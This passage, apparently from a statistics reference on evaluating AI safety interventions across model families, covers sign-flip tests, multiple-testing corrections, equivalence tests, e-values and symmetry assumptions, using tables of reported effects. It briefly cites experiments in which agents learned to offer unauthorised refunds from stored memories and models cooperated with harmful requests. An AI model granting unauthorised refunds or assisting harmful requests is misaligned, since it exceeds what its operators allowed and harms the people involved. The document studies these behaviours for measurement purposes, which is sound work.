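*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a suitable example, a separate experiment on memory. Agents stored records of past interactions that had received good feedback, then used them in new cases. Some learned bad habits this way, such as offering unauthorised refunds. The researchers tried a prompt-based safeguard in four domains. The table shows the reduction in unsafe responses in percentage points, averaged across models from the same developer. The averages and p-values were calculated for this report.

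| Developer | Sales | Service | Medical | Financial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 90 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Zhipu AI | 70 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 27.5 |
| xAI | 60 | 0 | −10 | 20 | 17.5 |
| MiniMax | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Alibaba (two models) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 6.25 |
| ByteDance (two models) | −10 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
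| Moonshot | −20 | 10 | −10 | 20 | 0 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0.172 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

The p-values for service and financial tasks are each below 0.05, but correcting for four tests requires 0.0125 or less, and no domain meets that. In both of those domains, three of the nine developers have an effect of exactly zero, so the p-value is no smaller than it would be with six developers. Some of these zeros were inevitable because, even before the safeguard, Anthropic's model gave no unsafe responses in any domain and OpenAI's gave none in the financial tasks. Researchers planning a study should therefore count only the families that show the harmful behaviour often enough for a reduction to be possible.

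The average over the four domains has a p-value of 0.016. If the researchers had named this average as their main outcome in advance, the p-value would have needed no correction. Choosing the average after seeing the table would be another way of picking the best result.

Another option is to flip the signs of all of a family's outcomes together and, for each sign pattern, record the largest standardised average among the outcomes. The analyst compares the largest observed average with this list. Ritzwoller and colleagues note that sign flips remain valid for a whole set of outcomes if reversing all their signs together leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This test accounts for the correlation between outcomes and does not divide the significance level among them, so even with six families it can give a p-value of 0.031. *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values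 and confidence intervals* develops related corrections for cluster trials.

### What a non-significant result means

With six families and a mean effect equal to the spread, the test misses a real effect 65% of the time. A p-value above 5% is therefore weak evidence that an intervention fails. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains that such a p-value does not distinguish between no effect and data too insensitive to detect one.

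Repeating a small study does not solve the problem. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) criticises replication projects that counted two non-significant results as a successful replication, since small enough samples will almost always produce that outcome. With five families, a two-sided randomization test at the 5% level can never give a significant result, so two laboratories testing an intervention that eliminates all harmful behaviour would both report a non-significant one.

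A researcher needs a different test to argue that an intervention makes no meaningful difference. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends equivalence tests, among other methods. The researcher first decides which effects are too small to matter, such as those between −5 and 5 points. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the average effect is 5 or more and one of the hypothesis that it is −5 or less. With five families and a 5% significance level, both tests reject only if all five effects lie between −5 and 5. The tool-reuse result, with its p-value of 0.109, falls far short of this standard because its confidence interval extends to a reduction of 20 points.

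### When to stop adding families

Suppose a researcher with a p-value of 0.109 from nine developers decides to test a tenth. If the tenth developer's model showed a reduction of more than 12 points on tool reuse, the p-value would halve to 0.055, and an eleventh with a reduction that large would bring it down to 0.027. But 0.027 would be a valid p-value only if the researcher had planned to test eleven developers from the start.

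Adding families after a nonsignificant result raises the false-positive rate, and the increase can be calculated exactly for small numbers. Suppose the intervention does nothing and the family effects are independent draws from one symmetric distribution. A researcher tests six families and adds a seventh only if the first result is not significant. The first test rejects with probability 2/64, or 3.1%. With seven families, four of the 128 sign patterns are significant even though one family's effect has the opposite sign from the rest. Six times out of seven, that family is among the first six, so the first test did not reject. This adds 4/128 × 6/7, or 2.7%, for a total of 5.8%. Allowing an eighth family raises the false-positive rate to 7.4%. A researcher who could continue without limit would eventually reject any true null hypothesis.

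The simplest solution is to fix the number of families before seeing any results. A researcher can also plan two tests and split a 5% level between them, with 2% for a test after seven families and 3% for one after ten. The first test can reach significance only if all seven effects have the same sign. Because the two levels add up to 5%, the overall false-positive rate cannot exceed 5%.

A researcher may, however, want to keep adding new models as they appear, with no fixed end point. E-values are a measure of evidence designed for this. One kind works like a series of fair bets against the null hypothesis. The researcher starts with one unit of capital and, before each new family, stakes half of the current capital at even odds on the family's effect being positive. Under symmetry, no such strategy increases the capital on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 units is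 at most 5%. *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* (2022) proves that tests with a threshold of this kind remain valid whenever the researcher decides to stop.

This freedom requires more families. Each positive effect multiplies the capital by 1.5, so it takes eight positive effects in a row to pass 20. A one-sided sign-flip test planned in advance needs only five. A single negative effect halves the capital and raises the requirement to eleven families. These bets use only the signs of the effects. *Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests* (2022) gives an e-value version of Fisher's test, and *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (2023) derives the best e-value for detecting a shift in normally distributed data.

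## Three hypotheses that the same test may be asked to judge

For outside code, the sign-flip test of the safety reminder gave a p-value of 0.004. That is strong evidence against a null hypothesis, but the same calculation can be used to test three different ones. A researcher may want to know whether the reminder ever changes anything, whether it helped on average in the nine developers' models, or whether it will help in untested models.

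To distinguish the three hypotheses, let pᵢⱼ(0) be the probability that family j does the harmful thing on prompt i without the intervention, and pᵢⱼ(1) the probability with it. The true effect in family j, θⱼ, is the average of pᵢⱼ(0) − pᵢⱼ(1) over the prompts. As before, the measured effect is θⱼ plus a sampling error.

| Null hypothesis | In symbols | Practical question |
|---|---|---|
| No-effect | pᵢⱼ(1) = pᵢⱼ(0) for every prompt i and family j | Does the intervention ever do anything? |
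| Fixed-family | (θ₁ + … + θ_q)/q = 0 | Did it help on average in the families tested? |
| Population | E[θ] = 0, where θ is the effect in a family drawn from a wider population | Will it help on average in families outside the study? |

If the no-effect null is true, so is the fixed-family null, because every θⱼ is zero. The reverse does not hold, since gains in some families can cancel losses in others. This difference underlies an old dispute between Jerzy Neyman and Fisher. Fogarty (2016), in *Studentized sensitivity analysis for the sample average treatment effect*, recounts how Neyman suggested in 1935 that tests built on a constant effect could reject too often in some field experiments if the effects varied. Fisher replied by questioning Neyman's grasp of the subject. Neyman wanted to test whether the average effect was zero, while Fisher preferred to test whether the treatment affected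 anyone at all.

### The no-effect null

Suppose a researcher runs the same prompts equally often with and without the intervention. If the intervention changes nothing, the two sets of responses differ only in their labels. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the measured effect, and both results are equally likely. Each family's measured effect is therefore distributed symmetrically about zero, as the sign-flip test requires. This holds even if one family's answers vary more than another's, because the swap is within each family.

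The argument depends on the two arms being alike in every other respect. If the researcher runs one arm in March and the other in April, and the provider updates the model in between, the arms may behave differently even when the intervention does nothing. Unequal arm sizes also make the symmetry slightly inexact. With 100 runs in one arm and 1,000 in the other, chance differences are skewed when harmful behaviour is rare.

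Statisticians call a null hypothesis sharp if it specifies every result the researcher did not see. In a medical trial, "no effect on anyone" implies that each treated patient would have had the same outcome without treatment. The researcher can then work out what every other assignment of the treatment would have produced and how unusual the actual result is among them. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) notes that Donald Rubin viewed such a test as a "stochastic proof by contradiction".

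The usual complaint about the no-effect null is that it is too easy to refute. Young (2023), in *Asymptotically Robust Permutation-based Randomization Confidence Intervals for Parametric OLS Regression*, notes that many consider sharp nulls restrictive because they leave no room for unspecified differences in how units respond. The complaint is stronger for language models, because a single family with enough prompts can refute the null. Gemini-3-Pro's improvement on outside code was about 65 standard errors. (This and the other calculations on the reminder data in this section were done for this reference.) Given that result, data from the other eight developers add nothing to the case against the null.

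The limits on small numbers of families do not apply to this hypothesis either. If the intervention changes nothing, the researcher can swap the two arms prompt by prompt instead of family by family, which gives far more than 2^q patterns. The secure-code experiment had too few developers for a significant sign-flip test, but three of its four models improved by at least 15 points on 450 tasks. With one run per task in each condition, a net gain that large is at least 3.2 standard deviations from zero, whichever tasks changed. That is enough to reject the no-effect null for those models, even with only four developers.

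Fogarty cites David Cox and Paul Rosenbaum in defence of testing this hypothesis. A rejection can reveal that a treatment affects different people differently, even if the experiment cannot yet describe the pattern, which gives researchers something to investigate. This is a good reason to run the test early in a research programme, but a rejection is a poor basis for deploying a safety measure, because a measure that made every model more dangerous would also refute the no-effect null.

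### The fixed-family null

For a claim about the average effect in the families tested, the list of families is given. A repetition of the study would use the same families, and only the responses (and perhaps the prompts) would come out differently. The uncertainty therefore comes from inside the families. If sⱼ is the standard error of the measured effect in family j, and the sampling errors are independent, the standard error of the average is

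SE = √( s₁² + … + s_q² ) / q

For outside code, this gives a standard error of 0.8 points and a 95% confidence interval of 36.8 to 40.1 points for the average over the nine developers. The sign-flip interval was 12.9 to 65.7 points. The narrower interval is the right one for a claim about these nine developers and the 371 tasks in the experiment. A claim about new tasks would need a somewhat larger standard error, since every model faced the same tasks.

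For tool reuse, the choice hardly matters. With 25 cases in each condition, the within-family standard error is at most 4.6 points, and the standard error based on the spread of the nine effects is 4.7, so sampling noise alone could account for nearly all of that spread.

Wu and Ding (2018), in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, give a randomization test for this hypothesis too. It applies to experiments with a fixed number of large groups, each containing treated and untreated units, such as a few families with many prompts each. The researcher divides the weighted average of the group effects by its within-group standard error, then reassigns the treatment labels at random inside each group and recalculates the ratio many times. The test is exact under the no-effect null. If only the average effect is zero, its false-positive rate is still at or below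 the significance level in large samples.

Dividing by the standard error matters here, although it made no difference in the sign-flip test. Relabelling individual runs changes the standard error as well as the average. Wu and Ding show that without the division, a test comparing two arms can reject too often, even in large samples, when the arms differ in both size and variance. In their simulations with three or four treatments, five units per treatment were clearly too few for the large-sample theory to apply, but it came much closer to holding with 20. The 25 tool-reuse cases per condition would probably be enough, though not by a wide margin.

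### Why the sign-flip test is cautious about fixed families

A researcher who applies the sign-flip test to the fixed-family null will usually err on the side of not rejecting. Take an invented intervention whose true effects in five families are +30, +30, −20, −20 and −20 points. They add up to zero, so the fixed-family null is true and the no-effect null is false. If the sampling error is negligible, the 32 sign patterns give these averages:

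| Distance of the average from zero (points) | Number of patterns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 6 |
| 12 | 4 |
| 16 | 6 |
| 24 | 2 |

Only the observed pattern and its exact opposite have an average of zero. All 32 patterns have averages at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 1. If sampling error shifted the observed average by a point or two, the p-value would still be at or near 1.

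Fogarty's analysis of paired experiments explains why. The real variance of the average comes only from sampling error, but the sign flips also treat the true effects as if they could have gone either way. For family effects, the two variances are

real variance = (s₁² + … + s_q²) / q²

variance under sign flips = (θ₁² + … + θ_q² + s₁² + … + s_q²) / q²

where the second is an average over repetitions of the experiment. In the example, the squared effects add up to 3,000. If each family has a sampling error of 3 points, the average really varies by 1.3 points, while the sign flips spread it over 11.0. The test compares the average with a yardstick about eight times too long.

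The false-positive rate stays below the significance level even when the measurements are very noisy. Five families can never give a significant two-sided result at the 5% level, so suppose the researcher tests at 10%, where rejection requires all five measured effects to have the same sign. If all five true effects were zero, that would happen 6.25% of the time. With the true effects above and a normally distributed sampling error of 20 points in every family, it happens only 0.6% of the time.

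The drawback is that the sign-flip test has less power. If every effect were 5 points higher, the families would show +35, +35, −15, −15 and −15, and the intervention would reduce harmful behaviour by an average of 5 points across these five families. With a sampling error of 3 points per family, that average is 3.7 standard errors from zero. The within-family standard errors give a p-value of about 0.0002, while the sign-flip test gives 0.625.

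Fogarty's result guarantees a conservative test only when the number of pairs is large. Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*, construct a counterexample with six pairs. In four pairs the treatment does nothing, but the two members differ by 1, so random assignment makes the measured difference +1 or −1 with equal probability. The fifth pair always gives +½ and the sixth always −½, so the average effect is zero. One time in 16, all four of the random differences are positive and the six differences add up to 4. Three of the 64 sign patterns give a total of at least 4, so the one-sided p-value is 0.047 and the test rejects at the 5% level. Its false-positive rate is therefore 6.25%. The excess is small, but researchers with six families cannot assume that the test is conservative.

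The same paper proves that this cannot happen when each unit has a yes-or-no outcome. The sign-flip test is then a valid test of zero average effect with any number of pairs. The theorem does not cover family effects, which are rates, but it does cover pairs of runs. A researcher could run each prompt twice in every family and toss a coin to decide which run gets the intervention. Flipping the signs of these pairs amounts to McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which exactly one run was harmful. Suppose each of the five families had 400 pairs of runs, and the intervention either only helped or only harmed within a family. Effects of +35, +35, −15, −15 and −15 would then mean 280 pairs in favour of the intervention and 180 against, a gap of 4.7 standard deviations. The test on all 2,000 pairs would detect this average improvement, which the test on five families misses.

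### The population null

The number of families is a hard limit only for the third hypothesis, which concerns families outside the study. The sign-flip test applies to it under three premises: a population of families exists, at least as a useful idealisation; the tested families' effects behave like independent draws from that population; and if the average effect in the population is zero, the effects are symmetric about zero.

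Ritzwoller and colleagues illustrate the third premise with households before and after a policy change. The researcher wants to know whether the average change is zero, and also assumes that increases and decreases of the same size are equally likely. Ritzwoller and colleagues warn that the hypothesis a researcher cares about is often broader than the one for which the test is exact. In this example, the test is exact for the hypothesis that the changes are symmetric about zero, but the hypothesis that they average zero is broader.

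The five-effect example looks different from this point of view. Suppose 40% of all families gain 30 points from the intervention and 60% lose 20, so that the population average is zero. The average over five randomly drawn families then has a standard deviation of 11.0 points, almost all of it from the luck of the draw. That is the same spread that was eight times too wide for the fixed-family null. (This population is not symmetric, however, so the test can still reject too often.)

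Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) make the same point with a simulation in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* They created a population of 10 million units in 100 clusters. The treatment effect was +1 in half the clusters and −1 in the other half, and the average was exactly zero. They repeatedly sampled 1% of the units at random, so all 100 clusters appeared in the data. Ordinary standard errors averaged 0.007, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true average 95% of the time. Clustered standard errors averaged 0.051, and their intervals contained it every time.

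In that simulation the clustered standard errors were far too large. But Abadie and colleagues explain that if the same 100 clusters had been a random sample from 1,000, the clustered standard errors would have been correct and the ordinary ones wrong. The data would look the same in both cases, so the researcher has to decide from knowledge of the study and its purpose whether the population of interest includes clusters outside the sample. For the reminder, the gap between the two standard errors (0.8 and 11.1 points on outside code) shows that the effect varies among developers, but the researcher can't use it to decide which standard error to report.

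A middle case may suit AI better than either extreme. In Abadie and colleagues' variance formula, the part due to differences between clusters shrinks as the sample covers more of the population. If only 12 developers made models of the relevant kind, and a researcher had tested nine of them, chosen at random, that part would shrink by three-quarters. The standard error for outside code would then be 5.6 points, half the figure for an unlimited population. This correction applies only to claims about those 12 developers as they are now, not to claims about next year's models.

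### Whether developers are a sample of anything

Researchers test the AI models they have access to, often the best-known ones, rather than a random sample of developers, and the model families that a forecast is about may not exist yet. Education researchers face a similar difficulty. Miratrix, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *An Applied Researchers’ Guide to Estimating Effects from Blocked Cluster Randomized Trials*, reanalysed 26 large trials in which the clusters were schools or classes and the blocks that contained them were typically districts. One trial of a reading reform had 37 schools in five districts. Miratrix and colleagues treat the blocks as fixed because it was often hard to think of them as a sample from any population. Most such trials also have too few blocks to estimate the effect in a wider population precisely.

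The same reasoning supports reporting a fixed-family result for a handful of AI developers. Miratrix and colleagues recommend this kind of inference when the question is whether an intervention can work in a specific set of sites. But a company deciding whether to put the reminder in a new model needs a forecast, and the nine measured effects are relevant only if the new model resembles the old ones in some way. Treating all ten families as draws from one population is a simple way to make that assumption explicit. It requires that, before seeing the results, the company had no reason to expect the new family to respond differently from the tested ones. The developers need not have been chosen at random. Someone who rejects every assumption of this kind can still report what happened in the nine families, but can't use the data to forecast the effect in the tenth.

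The forecast depends heavily on which population the new family belongs to. On outside code, the average effect was 65.7 points for the four American developers and 16.6 for the five Chinese ones. This split proves little because it was chosen after seeing the nine results. Still, a Chinese company would take a considerable risk by expecting its next model to show the overall average reduction of 38 points, and a smaller p-value would not lower that risk.

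The population null also concerns an average, while the company cares about one model. If the ten developers are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new one has a 1 in 10 chance of showing the smallest effect, and so a 90% chance of a measured effect above 1.4 points, the lowest of the nine so far. This statement is weaker than the average of 38.4 might suggest, but it is closer to what the company wants to know and does not require symmetry.

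### Equal weights or usage weights

So far every family has counted equally. A more general average is

θ_w = w₁θ₁ + … + w_qθ_q

where the weights w add up to 1. Equal weights give the effect in the average family. If each weight is the family's share of all use, the result is the effect on the average interaction with a model. Miratrix and colleagues draw the same distinction between the average school and the average pupil. They note that counting each person equally fits a utilitarian view, while a school principal may care more about the average school. Usage weights likewise suit a regulator interested in the total amount of harm. Equal weights are more natural for a developer with a new family, which has no users yet.

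The choice of weights can reverse the conclusion. In the five-effect example, the equally weighted average is zero. If the two families that gain 30 points have 70% of the users, the intervention reduces harmful behaviour by 15 points in the average interaction. If they have 20%, it increases harmful behaviour by 10 points. Suppose, using invented shares, that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI split 80% of all use equally and the other six developers share the rest. The safety reminder's average effect on outside code then rises from 38.4 points to 67.1.

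The choice of weights matters differently under each hypothesis. Under the no-effect null, every weighted average effect is zero, so the weights affect only the power of the test. Under the fixed-family null, each set of weights defines a separate hypothesis, and one can be true while another is false. Under the population null, equal and usage weights lead to the same hypothesis if usage is unrelated to the size of the effect, but to different hypotheses if the intervention works better in popular models.

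Analysts can also choose weights without noticing. Pooling all the runs weights each family by its number of runs, which may reflect only how much it cost to run. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, one model accounted for about 80% of the agents, so a pooled rate would mostly describe that model. Miratrix and colleagues advise weighting by size only when the sizes reflect something real. In 18% of their 50 comparisons from the 26 trials, the effects estimated by 19 methods differed by more than 0.10 standard deviations, partly because some methods weighted people equally and others weighted clusters equally.

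Unequal weights reduce the effective number of families. If the true effects vary between families with standard deviation τ, the weighted average has a standard error of at least τ√(w₁² + … + w_q²). With the invented usage shares above, nine developers give the same precision as about 4.5 equally weighted developers.

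## What symmetry requires and what happens when it fails

The sign-flip test is valid for the population null only if the effects are symmetric about zero when that null is true. This condition is different from equal variances, identical distributions and exchangeability, although people often confuse it with them.

### Differences between families that do no harm

*Life After Bootstrap* (Toulis, 2019) classifies randomization tests by which changes to the errors leave their distribution unchanged. If any reordering leaves it unchanged, the errors are exchangeable, which a permutation test requires. If any combination of sign flips leaves it unchanged, the errors are symmetric about zero. Neither property implies the other, as two invented cases show.

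Suppose an intervention does nothing, and a researcher runs 1,000 prompts on each of three families but only 25 on each of three others. With a prompt-level standard deviation of 60 points, the sampling errors are about 2 points in the first three families and 12 points in the others. The six estimated effects have unequal variances, so they are not exchangeable. But each is as likely to be positive as negative at any given size, so the sign-flip test is exact.

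Suppose an intervention reduces harmful behaviour by 5 points in four families out of five and increases it by 20 points in the fifth, so the average effect is zero. Six families drawn independently from this population have identically distributed, exchangeable effects with equal variances. But the effects are not symmetric around zero, because a 5-point reduction is common and a 5-point increase never happens.

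| Case | Equal variances | Exchangeable | Symmetric | Sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, unequal numbers of prompts | No | No | Yes | Exact |
| +5 in four families of five, −20 in the fifth | Yes | Yes | No | Rejects too often |

Many differences between families therefore don't invalidate the test. Under the null hypothesis, one family's effect could be +40 or −40 and another's +2 or −2, as long as both signs are equally likely in each family. Extreme values are also acceptable if they are equally likely in both directions. The sizes of the effects can even depend on each other, as long as the signs remain independent. For example, a difficult set of prompts might make every family's effect larger.

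### Approximate symmetry with many prompts

When an intervention changes nothing and both arms have the same number of runs, each cluster's estimated effect is exactly symmetric around zero, because swapping the arms flips its sign without changing its distribution. Canay, Romano and Shaikh (2017), in *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption*, prove that approximate symmetry is enough if every cluster contains many observations. Their theorem covers arms of unequal size, effects estimated by regression, and the non-zero values that an analyst tests when constructing a confidence interval.

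Let θ̂ⱼ be the effect estimated from the n observations in family j, and let θ₀ be the value under test. The theorem keeps the number of families q fixed and lets n grow. It assumes that the scaled estimation errors approach a limit,

√n (θ̂₁ − θ₀, …, θ̂_q − θ₀) → (S₁, …, S_q)

where the S's are independent and each is symmetric about zero. The central limit theorem usually provides such a limit, because an average of many observations is nearly normal and a normal distribution is symmetric about its mean. The variance of each S can be different. The theorem concludes that the false-positive rate approaches the chosen level as n grows. (This is for the version of the test that sometimes rejects at random. The ordinary version ends up at or below the level.)

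The proof works because the test's decision depends only on how the averages under the different sign patterns rank. With enough observations, the estimation errors are close enough to their limits to give the same ranking. The test then makes the same decision as it would on the S's, for which it is exact. This step would fail if two averages were tied in the limit by accident, so Canay and colleagues rule out such ties. Older large-sample theory for randomization tests let the number of patterns grow without limit, but here six families have 64 patterns however many prompts the researcher runs.

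Canay and colleagues checked the effect of unequal variances by simulation. Four of their eight clusters had a standard deviation of 1, and the other four had a standard deviation that varied from 0.1 to 5 across settings. Over 100,000 repetitions at each setting, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 5% of the time whatever the ratio. They also point out that the limits need only be symmetric, not normal, and can have infinite variance.

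The rarer the harmful behaviour, the more prompts are needed for symmetry to hold approximately. Suppose six families each misbehave in 1% of runs, and their developers know this rate accurately from long records. A researcher then runs each family on 25 prompts with an intervention that does nothing. Each family has a 78% chance of producing no harmful runs, which looks like a small improvement. There is a 22% chance that all six families appear to improve, in which case the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.031. With 2,500 prompts per family, about 25 runs would be harmful, and an apparent improvement would be roughly as likely as an apparent deterioration. This and the other calculations in this section were done for this reference.

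### The premise of a common effect

The theorem requires every estimate to aim at the same value θ₀. For a test of zero effect, this means that the true effect is zero in every family. If family j has its own true effect θⱼ, the scaled error splits into two parts:

√n (θ̂ⱼ − θ₀) = √n (θ̂ⱼ − θⱼ) + √n (θⱼ − θ₀)

The sampling part is nearly normal, as before. The other part grows without bound as n increases, so the scaled errors do not approach a limit and the theorem does not apply. Symmetry then has to come from the true effects, and adding prompts cannot produce it.

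More prompts can even make matters worse. In the population where four families in five gain 5 points and the fifth loses 20, sampling noise partly hides the lack of symmetry. With normally distributed noise and a prompt-level standard deviation of 60 points, a two-sided 5% test on six families has these false-positive rates:

| Prompts per family | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 7.0% |
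| 1,000 | 25.6% |
| Unlimited | 26.2% |

If the effects were symmetric, the rate would be 3.1% in every row. Large samples justify the test when all families share one effect, but they make its weakness easier to see when effects differ across families.

### Why safety effects are likely to be skewed

A rate of harmful behaviour can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. If a family misbehaves in b% of runs without the intervention, the intervention's effect must therefore lie between b − 100 and b percentage points, where a positive effect is an improvement. A family that misbehaves 5% of the time can improve by at most 5 points but could get worse by as much as 95. A family that never misbehaves cannot improve, and one that misbehaves 94% of the time can get at most 6 points worse.

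Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, observed this limit when they compared 12 AI agents on 1,072 simulated tasks. Each agent did every task twice, once told that it was trusted to act independently and once warned to watch for the safety risks of its actions. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour in most models. The Claude models improved little because their rates of unsafe behaviour were already low, which Jia and colleagues call a floor effect.

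Some interventions also backfire in a minority of families. *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark of answers to medical questions, tested the same added guidance on five models. Four improved on all three measures of quality, while DeepSeek got slightly worse on two.

A much more lopsided pattern appears in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026). They gave models abstract versions of harmful requests, with and without a cue that explicitly flagged the risk, and measured how often the models cooperated. They counted only prompt pairs in which a model had understood the request both times. The table gives the reduction in unsafe cooperation when the cue was present.

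| Family | Effect of the risk cue (points) |
|---|---|
| Yi | 14 |
| Kimi | 12 |
| DeepSeek | 10 |
| Qwen | 9 |
| Falcon, Phi, Mistral, GPT-OSS, Llama | 0 |
| GLM | −7 |
| Gemma | −43 |
| Baichuan | −50 |

Across all prompt pairs, the cue reduced unsafe cooperation by an average of only 0.4 points. This average combines moderate gains in four families with very large losses in two. A researcher who had tested only Yi, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen would have seen four improvements of similar size and had no reason to suspect the losses. The number of pairs differs between families, and some of these figures may be noisy, but sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain losses of 43 and 50 points.

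The direction of the skew depends partly on the families' starting unsafe rates. When families are already fairly safe, their unsafe rates can rise much more than they can fall, so a few large increases can offset many small decreases. When nearly all families are unsafe most of the time, only the decreases can be large. This is the case in the outside-code experiment, where every model was unsafe in at least 82% of cases without the reminder.

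### Many small gains and a few large losses

In the population with four gains of 5 points and one loss of 20, the skew towards losses produces false positives. A loss of 20 points is realistic, since the memory safeguard in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* raised Moonshot's rate of unsafe sales responses by that much.

Suppose a researcher measures six families so precisely that sampling error is negligible. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects only when all six effects have the same sign. Each effect has an 80% chance of being a gain, so the chance of six gains is 0.8⁶, or 26.2%, and the chance of six losses is less than 0.01%. The test rejects in 26% of studies even though the population average is zero. If the effects were symmetric, it would reject in 3.1%.

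The confidence interval is just as misleading in those studies. With six families it runs from the smallest effect to the largest, so it would be a narrow range around 5 points. The researcher would report a precisely measured benefit even though the intervention has no benefit on average.

With ten families, a single loss prevents a significant benefit. Nine gains of 5 and one loss of 20 add up to 25, and 257 of the 1,024 sign patterns sum to at least that much, so the two-sided p-value is 0.50. A false finding of benefit therefore requires all ten families to gain, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. Samples with six or more losses can also give a significant result, in the direction of harm, which brings the total probability of a false finding to 11.4%.

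| Families | Highest rate under symmetry | Rate in the skewed population |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1% | 26.2% |
| 7 | 4.7% | 21.0% |
| 8 | 4.7% | 16.9% |
| 9 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 11.4% |

The error rate falls as families are added because a larger sample is more likely to include one of the losers. With hundreds of families, though not with ten, the rate would approach 5%, because the average of many independent draws is nearly normal even when the population is skewed.

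Rarer and larger losses make the problem worse. In each row of the next table, the families without a loss gain 5 points and the average effect is zero.

| Share of families that get worse | Loss in those families (points) | False-positive rate with six families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 3.1% |
| 1 in 3 | 10 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 5 | 20 | 26.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 45 | 53.1% |
| 1 in 20 | 95 | 73.5% |

### Many small losses and a few large gains

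With the opposite skew, the test for a benefit loses nearly all its power. Suppose an intervention increases harmful behaviour by 5 points in four families out of five but reduces it by 45 in the fifth. On average it reduces harmful behaviour by 5 points.

With six families, a one-sided test for benefit at the 5% level rejects only if at most three of the 64 sign patterns give a sum at least as large as the observed one. This happens when all six families gain, or when five gain and the sixth loses 5. With two losses, the p-value is already 0.0625. Since only one family in five gains, the probability that at least five of six gain is 0.16%. The test therefore detects a real average benefit in about one study in 600, far less often than the 5% of studies in which it may reject a true null hypothesis.

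If the families that benefit gained 90 points instead of 45, the average benefit would be 14 points, but the power would still be 0.16%. With ten families and a gain of 45 points, the power is only 3.3%. In 26% of studies with six families, all six show a loss, and a researcher using a two-sided test would report significant harm from an intervention that is beneficial on average.

Such an intervention makes most families slightly less safe, so one can fairly question whether it is beneficial. A regulator concerned with total harm might still want it, and a developer who can test a new model before release could adopt it only where it works. Both would need to know about the rare large gains, which a p-value based on six families would almost never indicate.

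### With six families, only the signs count

With six families, a two-sided 5% test rejects only when all six effects have the same sign, so its false-positive rate depends only on the probability that each effect is positive. If that probability is one half in every family, the rate is 2/64, the same as under full symmetry. This holds even if gains are 5 points and losses are 40, as long as both are equally likely. The test therefore needs each effect to have a median of zero, which is a weaker condition than symmetry.

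In the population with four small gains and one large loss, the average effect is zero but the median is +5. Gains in all six sampled families are reasonable evidence that most families improve, which is true here. The error is to conclude that the average effect is also positive. A researcher can avoid it by claiming only that the intervention probably helps in more than half of families.

This simplification ends at seven families, because a result can then be significant even if one family's effect has the opposite sign, provided that effect is among the two smallest in size. Suppose each effect is +20 or −5 with equal probability, so zero is still a median. Six gains and one loss always count as a significant benefit because the loss is the smallest effect, but six losses and one gain never count as a significant harm because the gain is the largest. The false-positive rate is therefore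 9/128, or 7.0%, compared with 3.1% for six families. From seven families upwards, the result depends on the sizes of the effects as well as their signs, and a median of zero no longer guarantees that the false-positive rate stays within the test's level.

### How much asymmetry a result can withstand

A researcher who doubts symmetry can calculate how far it would have to fail to change the conclusion. Paul Rosenbaum developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for observational studies, where people may choose a treatment for reasons the researcher cannot see. He lets the odds of treatment within a matched pair differ from even by some factor and finds the largest factor at which the result remains significant.

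The same idea bounds the one-sided p-value when all q families show a positive effect. Suppose that under the null hypothesis the families are independent and each has a probability of at most p of showing a positive effect. The probability that all q effects are positive is then at most p^q, and so is the p-value. The result is therefore significant at the 0.05 level if p is at most 0.05^(1/q).

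| Families, all positive | Largest p (approximate) | Odds of a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 2.9 to 1 |

A unanimous result across six families is reliable only if the split between families helped and harmed is fairly even. It would already be unreliable if the intervention helped 65% of families slightly and harmed the rest badly enough to cancel the benefit. For the nine developers in the outside-code experiment, the result stays significant as long as the share helped is no more than about 72%. For a two-sided test, doubling the bound lowers these limits to 54% for six families and 66% for nine developers.

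These limits can also be interpreted directly. If the families are independent draws from one population, nine positive effects out of nine imply, with 95% confidence, that more than about 72% of families in that population would show a positive effect. This interpretation requires no assumption about effect sizes. Ten or fewer families, even if all show positive effects, therefore cannot rule out the population in which four in five gain and one in five loses. That takes at least 14 families, because 0.8¹⁴ is the first power of 0.8 below 0.05.

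A result with an exception needs a stronger assumption, namely that a positive effect has a probability of at most p whatever its size. If one family of nine has a negative effect and that effect is the smallest, two sign patterns have a sum at least as large as the observed one. Their probabilities add up to

p⁹ + p⁸(1 − p) = p⁸

so the limit is the one for eight unanimous families. This extra assumption is demanding. In the population with gains of 5 and losses of 20, an effect of size 5 is always positive.

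### Why the effects themselves cannot settle the question

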